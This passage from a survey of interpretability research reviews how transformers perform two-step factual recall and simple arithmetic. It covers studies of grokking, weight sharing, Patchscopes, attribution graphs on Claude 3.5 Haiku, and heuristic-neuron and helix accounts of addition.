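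*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy et al., 2026) confirmed this on the same kind of data. A network that ran a four-layer block twice needed about 7,000 passes through the training data to generalize to isolated facts, while one that ran the block four times needed about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer network recovered the bridge entity on questions about these facts but never completed the second step.

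Zhang and colleagues broke down the effect by the position of the isolated fact:

| First fact | Second fact | Separate weights | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composed | Composed | 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Composed | over 80% | 97% |
| Composed | Isolated | almost 0% | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | almost 0% | 84% |

Their appendix gives lower figures, about 80% and 60%, for shared weights when the first fact is isolated. They also found that deeper networks did better. On real facts from Wikidata, written as sentences, a network with shared weights correctly answered 66% of questions with two isolated facts.

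Sharing weights makes the facts available at both steps, but the second pass must also be able to identify the bridge entity from the first pass's output. When the block is trained on single facts, it receives "Texas" as a clean input vector. In a two-hop question, the second pass instead receives the first pass's output, which may represent Texas differently. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoLoop*, found that this mismatch can lead to wrong answers. They used two separate sets of 500 entities and trained on two-hop questions about only one set. Their network, which ran one block twice, correctly answered 71.1% of new questions about that set and 8.3% about the other.

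The lens decoded the bridge entity with a probability of about 1 in both sets, so the failures did not come from its absence. The block could also answer every individual fact in one pass. But the activation had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the clean input vector. Replacing about half of the activation with that vector, without further training, raised accuracy to nearly 100% in both sets.

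Zhang and colleagues argue that sharing weights forces the two forms into alignment, and they measured a similarity of 0.68 at the equivalent point. The two results may differ because Fu and colleagues used only two questions per composed fact, compared with 7.2, and Wang and colleagues had found that fewer questions delay generalization. Fu and colleagues' network might have improved with more questions or more training. Even so, it is a clear case of a network computing the right intermediate value, which a standard tool detects, but being unable to use it in the next step.

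*Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (Redman, Johnson and Robinson, 2026) studied longer chains. Each problem is a shuffled list of definitions, such as "a is up, b is the opposite of a, c is the same as b", and the network must work out the value of every variable. The study compared BERT, a 2018 transformer, with ALBERT, a version that shares weights between layers. After training on chains of four variables, BERT was at chance on the fifth and sixth, while ALBERT could continue the chain.

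In a small ALBERT, each definition attended mostly to the one before it, as it would in a step-by-step procedure. In a small BERT, attention in the later layers concentrated on a single token in the first definition, which the researchers interpret as a sign of a shortcut. This evidence comes only from attention patterns, and the researchers acknowledge they have not shown by intervention that ALBERT works through the chain in steps.

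Redman and colleagues then trained the networks on three versions of the task in sequence, each with a different kind of flip. Both networks forgot the earlier versions almost entirely unless the researchers kept at least a few old examples in the training data, and 1% of the old data was enough. On problems that combined different flips, the small ALBERT got the fifth variable right about 35% of the time, or nearly 60% with old examples included. It reached 85% when trained on combined problems from the start. ALBERT came close to that figure when the researchers introduced the combinations gradually, but BERT did not match the accuracy it reached with full training. Sharing weights therefore helped the network extend a procedure to longer chains, but was not enough for it to combine what it had learned separately.

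### Changing the training data instead

Wang and colleagues concluded that transformers need a way to share memory between layers. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* disputes this, because its ordinary network succeeded once the training data also presented each fact in the format of the second step. That format puts a meaningless placeholder before the fact, so "Texas" occupies the position where the network holds the bridge entity during a two-hop question.

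Position alone was not enough, since the network still failed on the isolated facts when only they appeared in the new format. The composed facts had to appear in it too, perhaps because they connect the format to the two-hop questions. Accuracy was partial when only some of the isolated facts appeared in the new format. These results come from a small world of 200 entities and 20 relations. With the 2,000 entities that Wang and colleagues used, accuracy was still incomplete when training stopped.

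The ordinary architecture can therefore learn to use isolated facts, so the claim that it must change is too strong. This remedy is still consistent with Wang and colleagues' account of the failure. The training data led the network to make each fact available for the second step individually, and a new fact would presumably need the same training.

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) proposed a smaller change in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*. They trained networks on single facts, without any two-hop questions, and added identity-bridge examples, in which the input and the answer are both the bridge entity, such as "Texas → Texas". In the simplest data, where each starting entity leads to only one possible answer, networks trained with these examples answered two-hop questions almost perfectly, while networks trained without them failed.

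To explain this, Lin and colleagues analysed a much simpler model. Each input token adds a fixed row of scores for the possible outputs, and the model picks the output with the highest total. With identity-bridge examples, training has the following effects:

1. "Texas → Texas" and "Texas, capital → Austin" make the row for Texas high for both Texas and Austin.
2. "Dallas, state → Texas" makes the row for Dallas high for Texas.
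3. Training favours rows that share a common structure, so the row for Dallas also becomes slightly higher for Austin than for other capitals.
4. In "Dallas, state, capital", the row for "capital" raises all the capitals, and the small preference in the row for Dallas selects Austin.

Lin and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, this model gets every two-hop question right with identity-bridge examples and every one wrong without them. It reaches Austin without ever looking up Texas, which they call a shortcut. They believe GPT-2-style networks use much the same shortcut, because those networks' scores have a similar structure to the simple model's and their accuracy falls in a similar way as the data become more complex. The simple model is nearly the reverse of Wang and colleagues' network, since it answers two-hop questions without having trained on any, but not in two steps.

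The shortcut works less well when each starting entity leads to more possible answers. Accuracy fell steadily as that number rose from one to nine, in both GPT-2 and three newer transformer designs. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* reports zero accuracy with identity-bridge examples when 20 relations could occur at either step. Stronger weight decay or smaller initial weights made GPT-2 more robust. They also brought its activations for "Dallas, state" closer to those for "Texas", so these networks may rely less on the shortcut.

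### Late generalization without the circuit

Wang and colleagues describe grokking as the gradual formation of the two-step circuit. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that either can occur without the other. Its experiments used networks with shared weights and the same 2,000-entity world. With the usual data, the network fitted its training examples after about 100,000 steps, began to recover the bridge entity for isolated facts over the next 200,000, and learned to use it reliably only after about a million.

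When they added training questions that used each isolated fact in both positions, the network needed only 300,000 steps, and the right bridge entity appeared in the middle layers for every correct answer they examined. The circuit could therefore form without grokking, although the added questions meant that the facts were no longer isolated.

When He and colleagues added questions that used the isolated facts only as the second step, accuracy again rose late, as in ordinary grokking, but this time the correct answers did not depend on recovering the right bridge entity. They call this fake grokking. Their evidence comes from the logit lens, which can miss a value that a network represents in another form, as it did in Chang and colleagues' experiments. But the networks also behaved differently when they had to learn something new.

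To test this, the researchers taught the trained networks 2,000 new facts. The fake-grokked network memorised them but could not combine them with old ones. The network with the two-step circuit could immediately use a new fact as the first step. When it needed a new fact for the second step, it recovered the right bridge entity and then failed, even though its weights were the same at both steps. To succeed, it needed either another long period of training or many more examples of the new facts in combination. It may have failed because it had learned the new facts only for clean input vectors and not for the form the bridge entity takes after the first pass. Fu and colleagues' result suggests this explanation, but He and colleagues did not test it.

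## Two-step factual questions in pretrained models

Researchers who train a small network on invented facts know which facts and combinations were in its training data. They have no such record for most commercial language models. When one of these models answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, researchers have to check whether it first identifies Texas and rule out a memorized link between Dallas and Austin.

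### Evidence for each step

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested the two steps separately in three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. They used 45,595 prompts of 52 types. A typical prompt was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder and the answer is Lula.

For the first step, they applied the logit lens at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and measured the probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They then replaced the song with one by someone else, such as "Thriller", and compared the two probabilities. At the best layer, the probability was higher with the original song in 71% of prompts for the smallest model and 78% for the largest, compared with 50% by chance. The title alone could produce this effect, because "Superstition" so often appears near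 Stevie Wonder's name. So they also kept the song and changed the relation, for instance to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". The probability was higher with the original relation in 63% of prompts for the smallest model and 76% for the largest.

For the second step, they calculated how the model's predictions would change if the activation moved slightly in the direction that most increases the score for "Stevie". The predictions would move towards those the model makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" in 64% of prompts for the smallest model and 61% for the largest. Larger models were therefore better at identifying the bridge entity but no better at using it.

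Both measures record only the direction of a shift, so a tiny shift counts as much as a large one. Neither requires the model to give the right answer. Yang and colleagues write that the evidence is strong for up to 23% of question types, with the two-step route used in more than 80% of cases. But the cutoff they applied to both steps together was only 64% (80% of 80%), and 12 of the 52 types passed it in the largest model.

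### Questions without a shortcut

None of this excludes a direct link between the song and the mother's name. Later the same year, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a set of 7,232 questions designed to exclude one. They filtered in several stages:

1. They chose pairs of facts that people seldom combine, such as a person's birth year and the city that hosted the Winter Olympics that year.
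2. They searched about 4.8 billion documents from six public collections and dropped any question whose subject and answer appeared in the same document.
3. For each model, they dropped questions it still got right when the prompt said only "the person" instead of giving a name, since it could have guessed those.
4. They dropped cases in which the model wrote out the bridge entity or listed several possible answers.
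5. They scored a model only on questions for which it knew both facts individually.

The results for the two best of 41 models depended almost entirely on the type of bridge entity:

| Bridge entity | Questions in the set | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

Years make up 96% of the set because the document search removed most of the other questions, so the overall score measures little besides performance on years. GPT-4o got 92.8% right when it could write out its reasoning, and there were almost no questions that it got right without writing but wrong with it.

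Yang and colleagues speculate that models do well with countries because their training text more often presents facts about countries together or already combined. That would fit the results from small networks, which could use a fact as the second step only if their training had included examples of using it there. Text often describes a country indirectly and then mentions its anthem or currency, but it seldom identifies 1984 only as someone's birth year and then names that year's Nobel laureate.

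To measure the effect of shortcuts, the researchers built a second set of questions with the same mix of types but without the filters. Models scored about three times as high on it. The researchers also checked an older test about celebrities and found that for 85% of its questions, the subject and answer appeared together in a single public collection of training text.

However, a model may not have learned the link between two terms that appear together in a document, so the filters probably removed some questions that models answer in two steps. The filters also favour obscure subjects. A model may be able to state an obscure person's birth year when asked for it but fail to use it within a longer question.

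The best evidence that a pretrained model can answer two-step questions without having memorized the subject and answer together comes from OLMo 7B. Its developers published its training data in order, so researchers could confirm that no question's subject had appeared in the same training sequence as its answer. They tested 110 such questions on 557 checkpoints saved during training. OLMo answered 13 correctly at some point, and in 12 of those cases it had learned the individual facts first.

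### Running out of layers

A model can recall two facts separately and still fail to combine them. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) proposed that this often happens because the model identifies the bridge entity in a layer too late for the second lookup. The study tested six models from the Llama and Pythia families on prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono.

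They read the activations with Patchscopes, which uses the model itself to translate its activations into text. The researcher writes a second prompt that lists names with descriptions, replaces the last item with the activation, and has the model continue the text. If it continues with "John Lennon", the activation probably encoded him. This can work in early layers where the logit lens shows nothing recognisable.

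On questions that the 40-layer Llama 2 13B answered correctly, Patchscopes found the bridge entity at the word "Imagine" in 49% of cases, on average first at layer 8. It found the answer at the end of the prompt in 71% of cases, on average first at layer 17. The order was the same in the other models. When Yang and colleagues used Patchscopes on Mistral 7B, it recovered countries more often than years, so some of the trouble with years may begin at the first step.

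The direct evidence that failures occur because the bridge entity appears too late is weaker. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared an average of 0.2 to 3 layers later on failed questions than on correct ones. In the other two, it appeared slightly earlier.

Biran and colleagues also tried a fix they call back-patching. They copied an activation from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position and ran the model from there, which gave it a second pass through some of its layers. Weight sharing does something similar in the small networks. At least one choice of layers produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of failed questions, depending on the model and the position.

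A 40-layer model offers 780 such choices, and one success among them was enough, so the percentages are an upper limit on what the method could fix. The repairs are probably not accidents, since an arbitrary disturbance would seldom produce "Yoko Ono". But not all of them show that knowledge was missing from the upper layers. In 33% to 65% of failures, Patchscopes had already found the right answer at the end of the prompt, and the model then gave a different one. The survey by Pan and colleagues describes a 2025 study by Yu and others that suggests the bridge entity competes with the answer, and that the upper layers sometimes promote it so strongly that it outranks the answer.

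### How an attribution graph is built

Patchscopes and the logit lens show what a model represents at one place. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced attribution graphs to show how one representation leads to another. Each graph covers one prompt and one output token.

The researchers first replace the MLPs, because a single MLP neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. The replacement is a cross-layer transcoder, a network made of units called features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The researchers train the transcoder to reproduce the original MLP outputs, with a penalty for having many features active at once. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, they trained 30 million features, of which about 235 are active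 at a typical token. They label a feature by looking at the text that activates it, so one that responds to mentions of Texas becomes a "Texas" feature.

On its own, this replacement chose the same next token as the original 18-layer test model only half the time on a varied sample of text. The researchers therefore make two corrections for each prompt. They add error nodes that supply any difference between the transcoders' output and the real MLPs' output. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each position attends to each other position) and the model's rescaling steps at their values from the original run. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is no evidence that the two work in the same way.

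With those parts frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear, and the weight of an arrow from source s to target t is

A(s → t) = aₛ × w(s → t)

Here aₛ is the source's activation, and w is the total amount that each unit of that activation adds to the target's input through all routes that bypass other features. The values of the arrows into a feature add up to its input, and the feature is active only if that input exceeds a threshold.

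Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4, and that w is 0.5 between it and a feature that promotes "Austin". The arrow from "Texas" to "Austin" then has a weight of 4 × 0.5 = 2. If a "say a capital" feature adds 1.5, the total input is 3.5, which exceeds a threshold of 3 and makes the "Austin" feature active. Without "Texas", the input would be only 1.5 and the "Austin" feature would be inactive. Its whole activation therefore depends on "Texas", even though the arrow represents only 2 of the 3.5 units of input.

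A full graph can have millions of arrows. The researchers prune it by keeping the nodes and arrows that most influence the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph accounts for by about a fifth. They then group the remaining features by hand. For example, three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts might become one node. They tried to automate the grouping, but none of the methods they tested worked well enough.

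Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that is active on text following "(b)", but it doesn't show how the model picked out 1945, because that happened in the computation of attention patterns. Error nodes also leave gaps, since nothing in the graph leads into them.

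### Dallas, Texas and Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their opening example was the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin".

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group of features that promote the names of capitals in general. That group and the Texas features together activate features that promote "Austin", and each also raises the score for "Austin" directly. The graph also has positive arrows from Dallas to Austin that bypass Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model performs genuine two-step reasoning alongside a shortcut.

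Because the graph describes the stand-in, they tested it by intervening in the model itself. They suppressed one group of features at a time by setting its activations to a negative multiple of their original values:

| Suppressed group | Effect inside the model | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas and "say Austin" fall, "say a capital" hardly changes | Other state capitals |
| Capital | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" fall, Texas hardly changes | |
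| Say a capital | | Words that are not capitals |

The pattern fits a model that works out the state and the kind of answer separately and then combines them. A single stored link from the whole sentence to "Austin" would not produce this pattern, because it would not represent the two separately.

They then ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas and noted which features represented California. On the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for other places, though places that were not US states needed a stronger intervention.

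The swap is the most convincing result, because a model that relied only on a stored pair would not be expected to produce Sacramento. It also gives a rough idea of how strong the shortcut is, since "Dallas" was still in the prompt and its direct push towards "Austin" did not prevent the change. But the researchers could choose how strongly to activate California, so the experiment does not show how much each route contributes in normal use.

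The direct arrow from Dallas to Austin may also be partly a product of the transcoder. A cross-layer feature can represent a computation that the original model spreads over several layers, which shortens chains. Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length of 2.3 with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones. An arrow that seems to bypass Texas might therefore leave out steps the model did take. Still, other research supports the idea that models have such shortcuts. Pan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ju and others, who traced failures in editing a model's knowledge to neurons that link the first and last entities directly. With such a link, a model edited to believe that Houston is the capital of Texas could still answer "Austin" to the Dallas question.

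Some of the agreement between the graph and the interventions is guaranteed. Since a cross-layer feature writes to many layers, the researchers hold their changes in place up to a chosen layer. If they suppress Dallas up to layer 10, a Texas feature in layer 8 changes by exactly the amount its arrow from Dallas predicts, because everything else that could affect it stays fixed. The model can behave differently from the graph only beyond layer 10. Lindsey and colleagues point this out and treat the effect on the model's answer as the most important check. They also fixed their labels and groups before the interventions, so they could not adjust them to suit the results.

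The examples are also selected. Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their cases as proof that a mechanism exists. The Dallas graph is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku used Texas on this question, but it cannot show how often the model answers this way, especially if the method works best when a computation divides into a few clear steps.

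### Moving a bridge entity between tasks

The California features came from the Oakland prompt, whose correct answer is Sacramento, so they could have encoded some of that answer too. A stronger test would take the bridge entity from a question with a different kind of answer.

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes a test of this kind on Google's Gemma-2-27B. The prompts never state the task, as in "Toronto, Ottawa. Sydney, Canberra. Mumbai, New Delhi. Shanghai,". The model has to infer that the task is to name the capital of each city's country. Here the answer is Beijing and the bridge entity is China. With 20 examples in the prompt, Gemma did this accurately.

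Other puzzles paired universities with the calling codes of their countries. The researchers copied the output of two neighbouring attention heads from a calling-code puzzle into a capital puzzle. If that output carries only the country, copying it from a puzzle about a Canadian university should push the model towards Ottawa, which answers neither puzzle. After the change, the capital of the calling-code puzzle's country was among the model's ten most probable answers at least 73% of the time and was the top answer more than 40% of the time. Before the change, it had typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands.

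This is a cleaner demonstration than the Dallas swap, because neither prompt contains the answer the model switches to. It also involves many prompts and only a very small part of the network. These heads had a larger effect when the prompt included more examples. The 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma was much less accurate on the puzzles, and the researchers found only a weak and noisy form of the same circuit in it.

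### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

The studies so far suggest that the bridge entity appears in the lower layers and the answer in the upper ones. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (January 2026) reported that this order is often reversed. They used Patchscopes on GPT-J-6B and Llama 3-8B, with two-, three- and four-step questions that the models answered correctly. For each question, they recorded the earliest layer at which they could decode the first bridge entity at the question's subject, and the earliest at which they could decode the answer at the last token.

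In Llama 3, the answer to four-step questions appeared at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. The paper calls this layer-order inversion and states that it does not occur with two-step questions. That is true on average, since the bridge entity appeared at layer 4.6 and the answer at layer 10.1. But where both entities could be decoded, the answer came first in 37% of individual two-step questions, 46% of three-step questions and 70% of four-step questions.

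Liu and colleagues propose that the lower layers recall many loosely related facts at once, possibly including the answer, and that attention in the upper layers then selects from them. Under this proposal, recalling facts step by step would be only the most common pattern. They also cite a 2024 study in which models still answered some multi-step questions after researchers removed the models' knowledge of the first step.

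The earliest layer is a fragile measure because one accidental match is enough to set it. Patchscopes is noisy in the lower layers, where the model may name a well-known country for no particular reason. Keeping only the outputs most similar to the question shrank the gap in Llama 3 from 1.4 layers to 0.8 with one filter and 0.2 with another. In GPT-J, four-step questions followed the expected order on average, with the first bridge entity at layer 5.4 and the answer at 9.5.

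An answer that appears early may also have little effect on the output. When Liu and colleagues corrupted activations in the lower layers, the last few tokens mattered more than the subject in GPT-J but much less in Llama 3. So Llama 3, which showed the clearer inversion, depended less on the early answer. Similarly, the logit lens detected the bridge entity in the small trained networks before they had begun to use it.

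The inversion would also be expected if a model has a shortcut as well as a chain of steps. The questions came from an existing collection, and the researchers did not exclude those whose subject and answer often appear together, so an early trace of the answer could reflect a shortcut like the direct arrow from Dallas to Austin. The results are a good reason not to infer a sequence of steps from layer order alone, but they don't undermine the swap experiments, which never relied on that order.

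### Answers without written reasoning

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested two larger models with open weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which had to answer without writing any reasoning. In a second condition, filler such as a row of dots or the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on came between the question and the answer. The table gives accuracy without and with filler, in that order.

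| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step letter question | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Sum of two facts | The atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, added | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Equations | If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Three-step questions are harder. Brauer and colleagues cite a measurement by Greenblatt in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 18% of them right without written reasoning and 34% with 300 counting tokens as filler. These scores are not comparable with the earlier 8%, because the questions are different and may include facts the model didn't know. Few web pages give the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, though, so a model that answers such a question correctly is unlikely to be relying on a stored pair.

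Dots could help by giving the model more positions in which to work in parallel. For instance, it can retrieve one atomic number at one dot and the other at a later dot. The dots don't add layers. At layer 20, a dot can use what earlier positions computed only up to layer 19, so the longest possible chain of operations is the same as before. Filler placed before the question did not help, as one would expect, since those positions can't attend to a question that comes after them.

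Logit lens results support this explanation. In DeepSeek V3, the first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. On questions the model got wrong, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had retrieved the facts but failed to combine them.

The researchers tested whether the model uses what the dots contain by copying the stored attention data for the dots from a source question into another question. They paired questions such as "the age at which Mozart died plus 93" with questions that added the same number to a different fact. The source question's answer rose from about 96th place to 11th among the model's candidates, and the model gave it outright in 13% of cases. With the equations, 35% of answers changed but only 6% became the source question's answer. The dots therefore carry part of the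 computation, but the model probably still takes some information from the question itself.

Without filler, the example equation showed no layer-order inversion. The model has to get from 51 to 102, 81, 243 and finally 164, and these values appeared at the answer position in that order, from lower layers to higher ones. With filler, the same sequence was spread across the dots. An invented equation has no familiar answer for the lower layers to recall, which may be why the steps appear in order here but often do not in questions about well-known facts.

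## Arithmetic inside language models

Researchers can compare a model's arithmetic with the textbook procedure of working column by column and carrying. By contrast, recalling the capital of the state containing Dallas has no standard procedure, so they have to guess which steps a model might take. When researchers examined models doing short sums, they mostly did not find the textbook procedure, even where the answers were right.

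### Neurons that each narrow down the answer

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four pretrained models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used prompts such as "226 − 68 =", and only those that the model answered correctly. These models read each number up to some limit (about 1,000 in Llama3-8B) as a single token, so the prompt has four tokens and the answer has one.

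Researchers located the circuit for arithmetic by activation patching, replacing the output of one attention head or MLP at a time with its output from another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and the MLPs in the upper half of the network produce the answer there.

The researchers then looked at single neurons in those MLPs. A neuron activates when its input vector matches a certain pattern, and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. One neuron in layer 24 activates on subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to remainders (such as whether the first number is even), to digit patterns or to two equal numbers. Nikankin and colleagues call each of these a heuristic.

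No one heuristic settles the answer to 226 − 68. Suppose two more neurons, invented here but of kinds the researchers found, favour results that end in 8 and results between 140 and 165. If each neuron adds one point to the numbers it favours, the scores are:

| Candidate | 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | 140 to 165 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **158** | 1 | 1 | 1 | **3** |
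| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The correct answer gets the highest score, although no single neuron identifies it and no step borrows a ten. The real model uses far more neurons, which contribute by different amounts.

Nikankin and colleagues tested how much of the model's performance such neurons explain by replacing everything outside the circuit with average activations and measuring how high the correct answer still scored relative to the top-scoring token. On a scale from 0 (everything replaced) to 1 (the intact model), the circuit scored 0.96 on average, and the score stayed high when they kept only 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5%. They describe the 0.96 as 96% of the model's performance, but it is not the percentage of answers the circuit got right, because a correct answer can score almost as high as the wrong one that beats it.

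A program matched 91% of the top neurons to at least one heuristic. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the prompts it applied to fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and by less on other prompts. In Pythia, switching off 25 neurons per layer, chosen only because their heuristics fitted the prompt, brought accuracy close to zero. The labels therefore identify neurons that affect the model's answers, but they may miss some of what those neurons do, since the researchers drew up the list of heuristics by looking for patterns a person would recognise, a limitation they acknowledge.

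They also expected Llama3-8B to fail on sums that too few heuristics covered. But in a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the sums it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the sums it got right, though those neurons raised the correct answer's score slightly less.

### Addition by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how models represent numbers. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. The activation for a number *a* turned out to be close to

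helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …]

with one cosine and one sine for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100, and a fixed matrix C. Each pair works like a dial that completes a turn every T numbers. The plain *a* stretches the circles into a helix.

Adding two numbers on such a dial means adding their angles. One unit on the dial with period 10 is 36°, so 36 sits at 216° (six units) and 59 at 324° (nine units). The angles sum to 540°, a full turn plus 180°, which is the position of 5. One unit on the dial with period 100 is 3.6°, so 36 sits at 129.6° and 59 at 212.4°, which sum to 342°, the position of 95. The first dial is still useful because neighbouring numbers on the second are so close together that a little noise would turn 95 into 94 or 96. The first dial keeps those three far apart, and the linear part distinguishes 95 from 195.

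To check that GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran it on a different sum and patched in their nine-number helix fit for the original sum's first number. This raised the score of the original sum's correct answer by up to 7.21. Patching in the model's real activation raised it by 8.34, and a generic compression to nine dimensions raised it by 6.13. GPT-J's attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers' helices to the last position. MLPs 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into an answer.

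Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the MLPs combine the helices for two numbers into a helix for their sum. They suspect the MLPs use something like the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The "rotation" therefore describes the inputs and outputs of those layers, but not how they do the addition. The helix for the sum also fitted less well in Llama3.1-8B, by far the most accurate of the three models, and they think this model probably uses a modified method.

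### Whether the two accounts conflict

Much of the apparent conflict between the heuristic and helix accounts comes from describing the same thing at two levels. A neuron for results ending in 8 responds to one position in a cycle of period 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the activity of GPT-J's most important neurons rises and falls with the periods of their helix. Replacing the neurons' inputs with fitted waves of those periods preserved about three-quarters of the performance. A collection of heuristic neurons could well fill the gap in layers 14 to 18.

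Some evidence does not fit the rotation account. Ameisen and colleagues found important features in Claude 3.5 Haiku for numbers that start with particular digits, which rotation cannot describe. The helix also does worse outside addition and subtraction. When GPT-J multiplied a number by 1.5, the helix fit recovered less of the answer's score than the generic compression did (5.16 against 6.65). Nikankin and colleagues, by contrast, found heuristics for all four operations. Rotation is a good partial account of addition in GPT-J, but not yet an account of how language models do arithmetic in general. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that it may be one method among several in the same model.

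### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Attribution graphs give a third view, which has elements of both. In the graph for "calc: 36+59=", Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku computes the sum along separate paths. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, which lead to a sum ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

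The link between the digits and their sum is what the researchers call a lookup-table feature, which is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Ameisen and colleagues show why a network needs this extra step. Suppose a feature with threshold *t* reads two digits directly and has to recognise every pair that adds up to 5. If *u* is what the first digit contributes and *v* what the second contributes, then it must be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3:

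u(1) + v(4) > t and u(2) + v(3) > t

Adding these gives [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)] > 2t, so at least one of the two brackets also exceeds *t*. The feature is therefore also wrongly active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Features for particular pairs of digits avoid this problem, and a later feature can combine all the pairs that give the same result.

Interventions mostly agreed with the graph. Suppressing the features for the final 6 shut down the last-digit path but left the feature for sums near 92 largely intact, and the model answered 98. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact answers. An answer of 98 would fit the model adding 9 to itself, but the same logic predicts 92 when the 9 is suppressed, and the model answered 91. Suppressing the lookup features spread the model's answer over a range of about five numbers, as one would expect if it retained the sum's rough size but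 lost the last digit.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the graph of how it produced 95 contained the same two paths as before and no carrying. Graphs can leave things out, so the missing carry is weak evidence by itself. The interventions strengthen the case, because the tens digit in column addition depends on the carry, whereas here the estimate of 92 remained even without the last-digit path. The researchers think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process that gave it no insight into its own method.

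### The same parts in other contexts

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like "36 + 59 = 95", which is evidence that it isn't a stored fragment of that sum. One example is a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement starts at minute 6, each one lasts 38 or 39 minutes, and the model has to predict that it ends at minute 45. Another is a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which came out in 1995. One can get that year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model changed the year to 1998, which fits the addition because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

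The model may also compute a sum as a step towards the answer. Haiku completes `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==` with 27. The features for 4 + 5 push it towards writing "9", but other features detect that a multiplication follows and let it use the 9 as an intermediate value.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) looked for this kind of reuse in three Llama-3 models in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* They identified the important neurons separately for symbolic sums, word problems and Python code, and found a compact set that all three formats share. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected over 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

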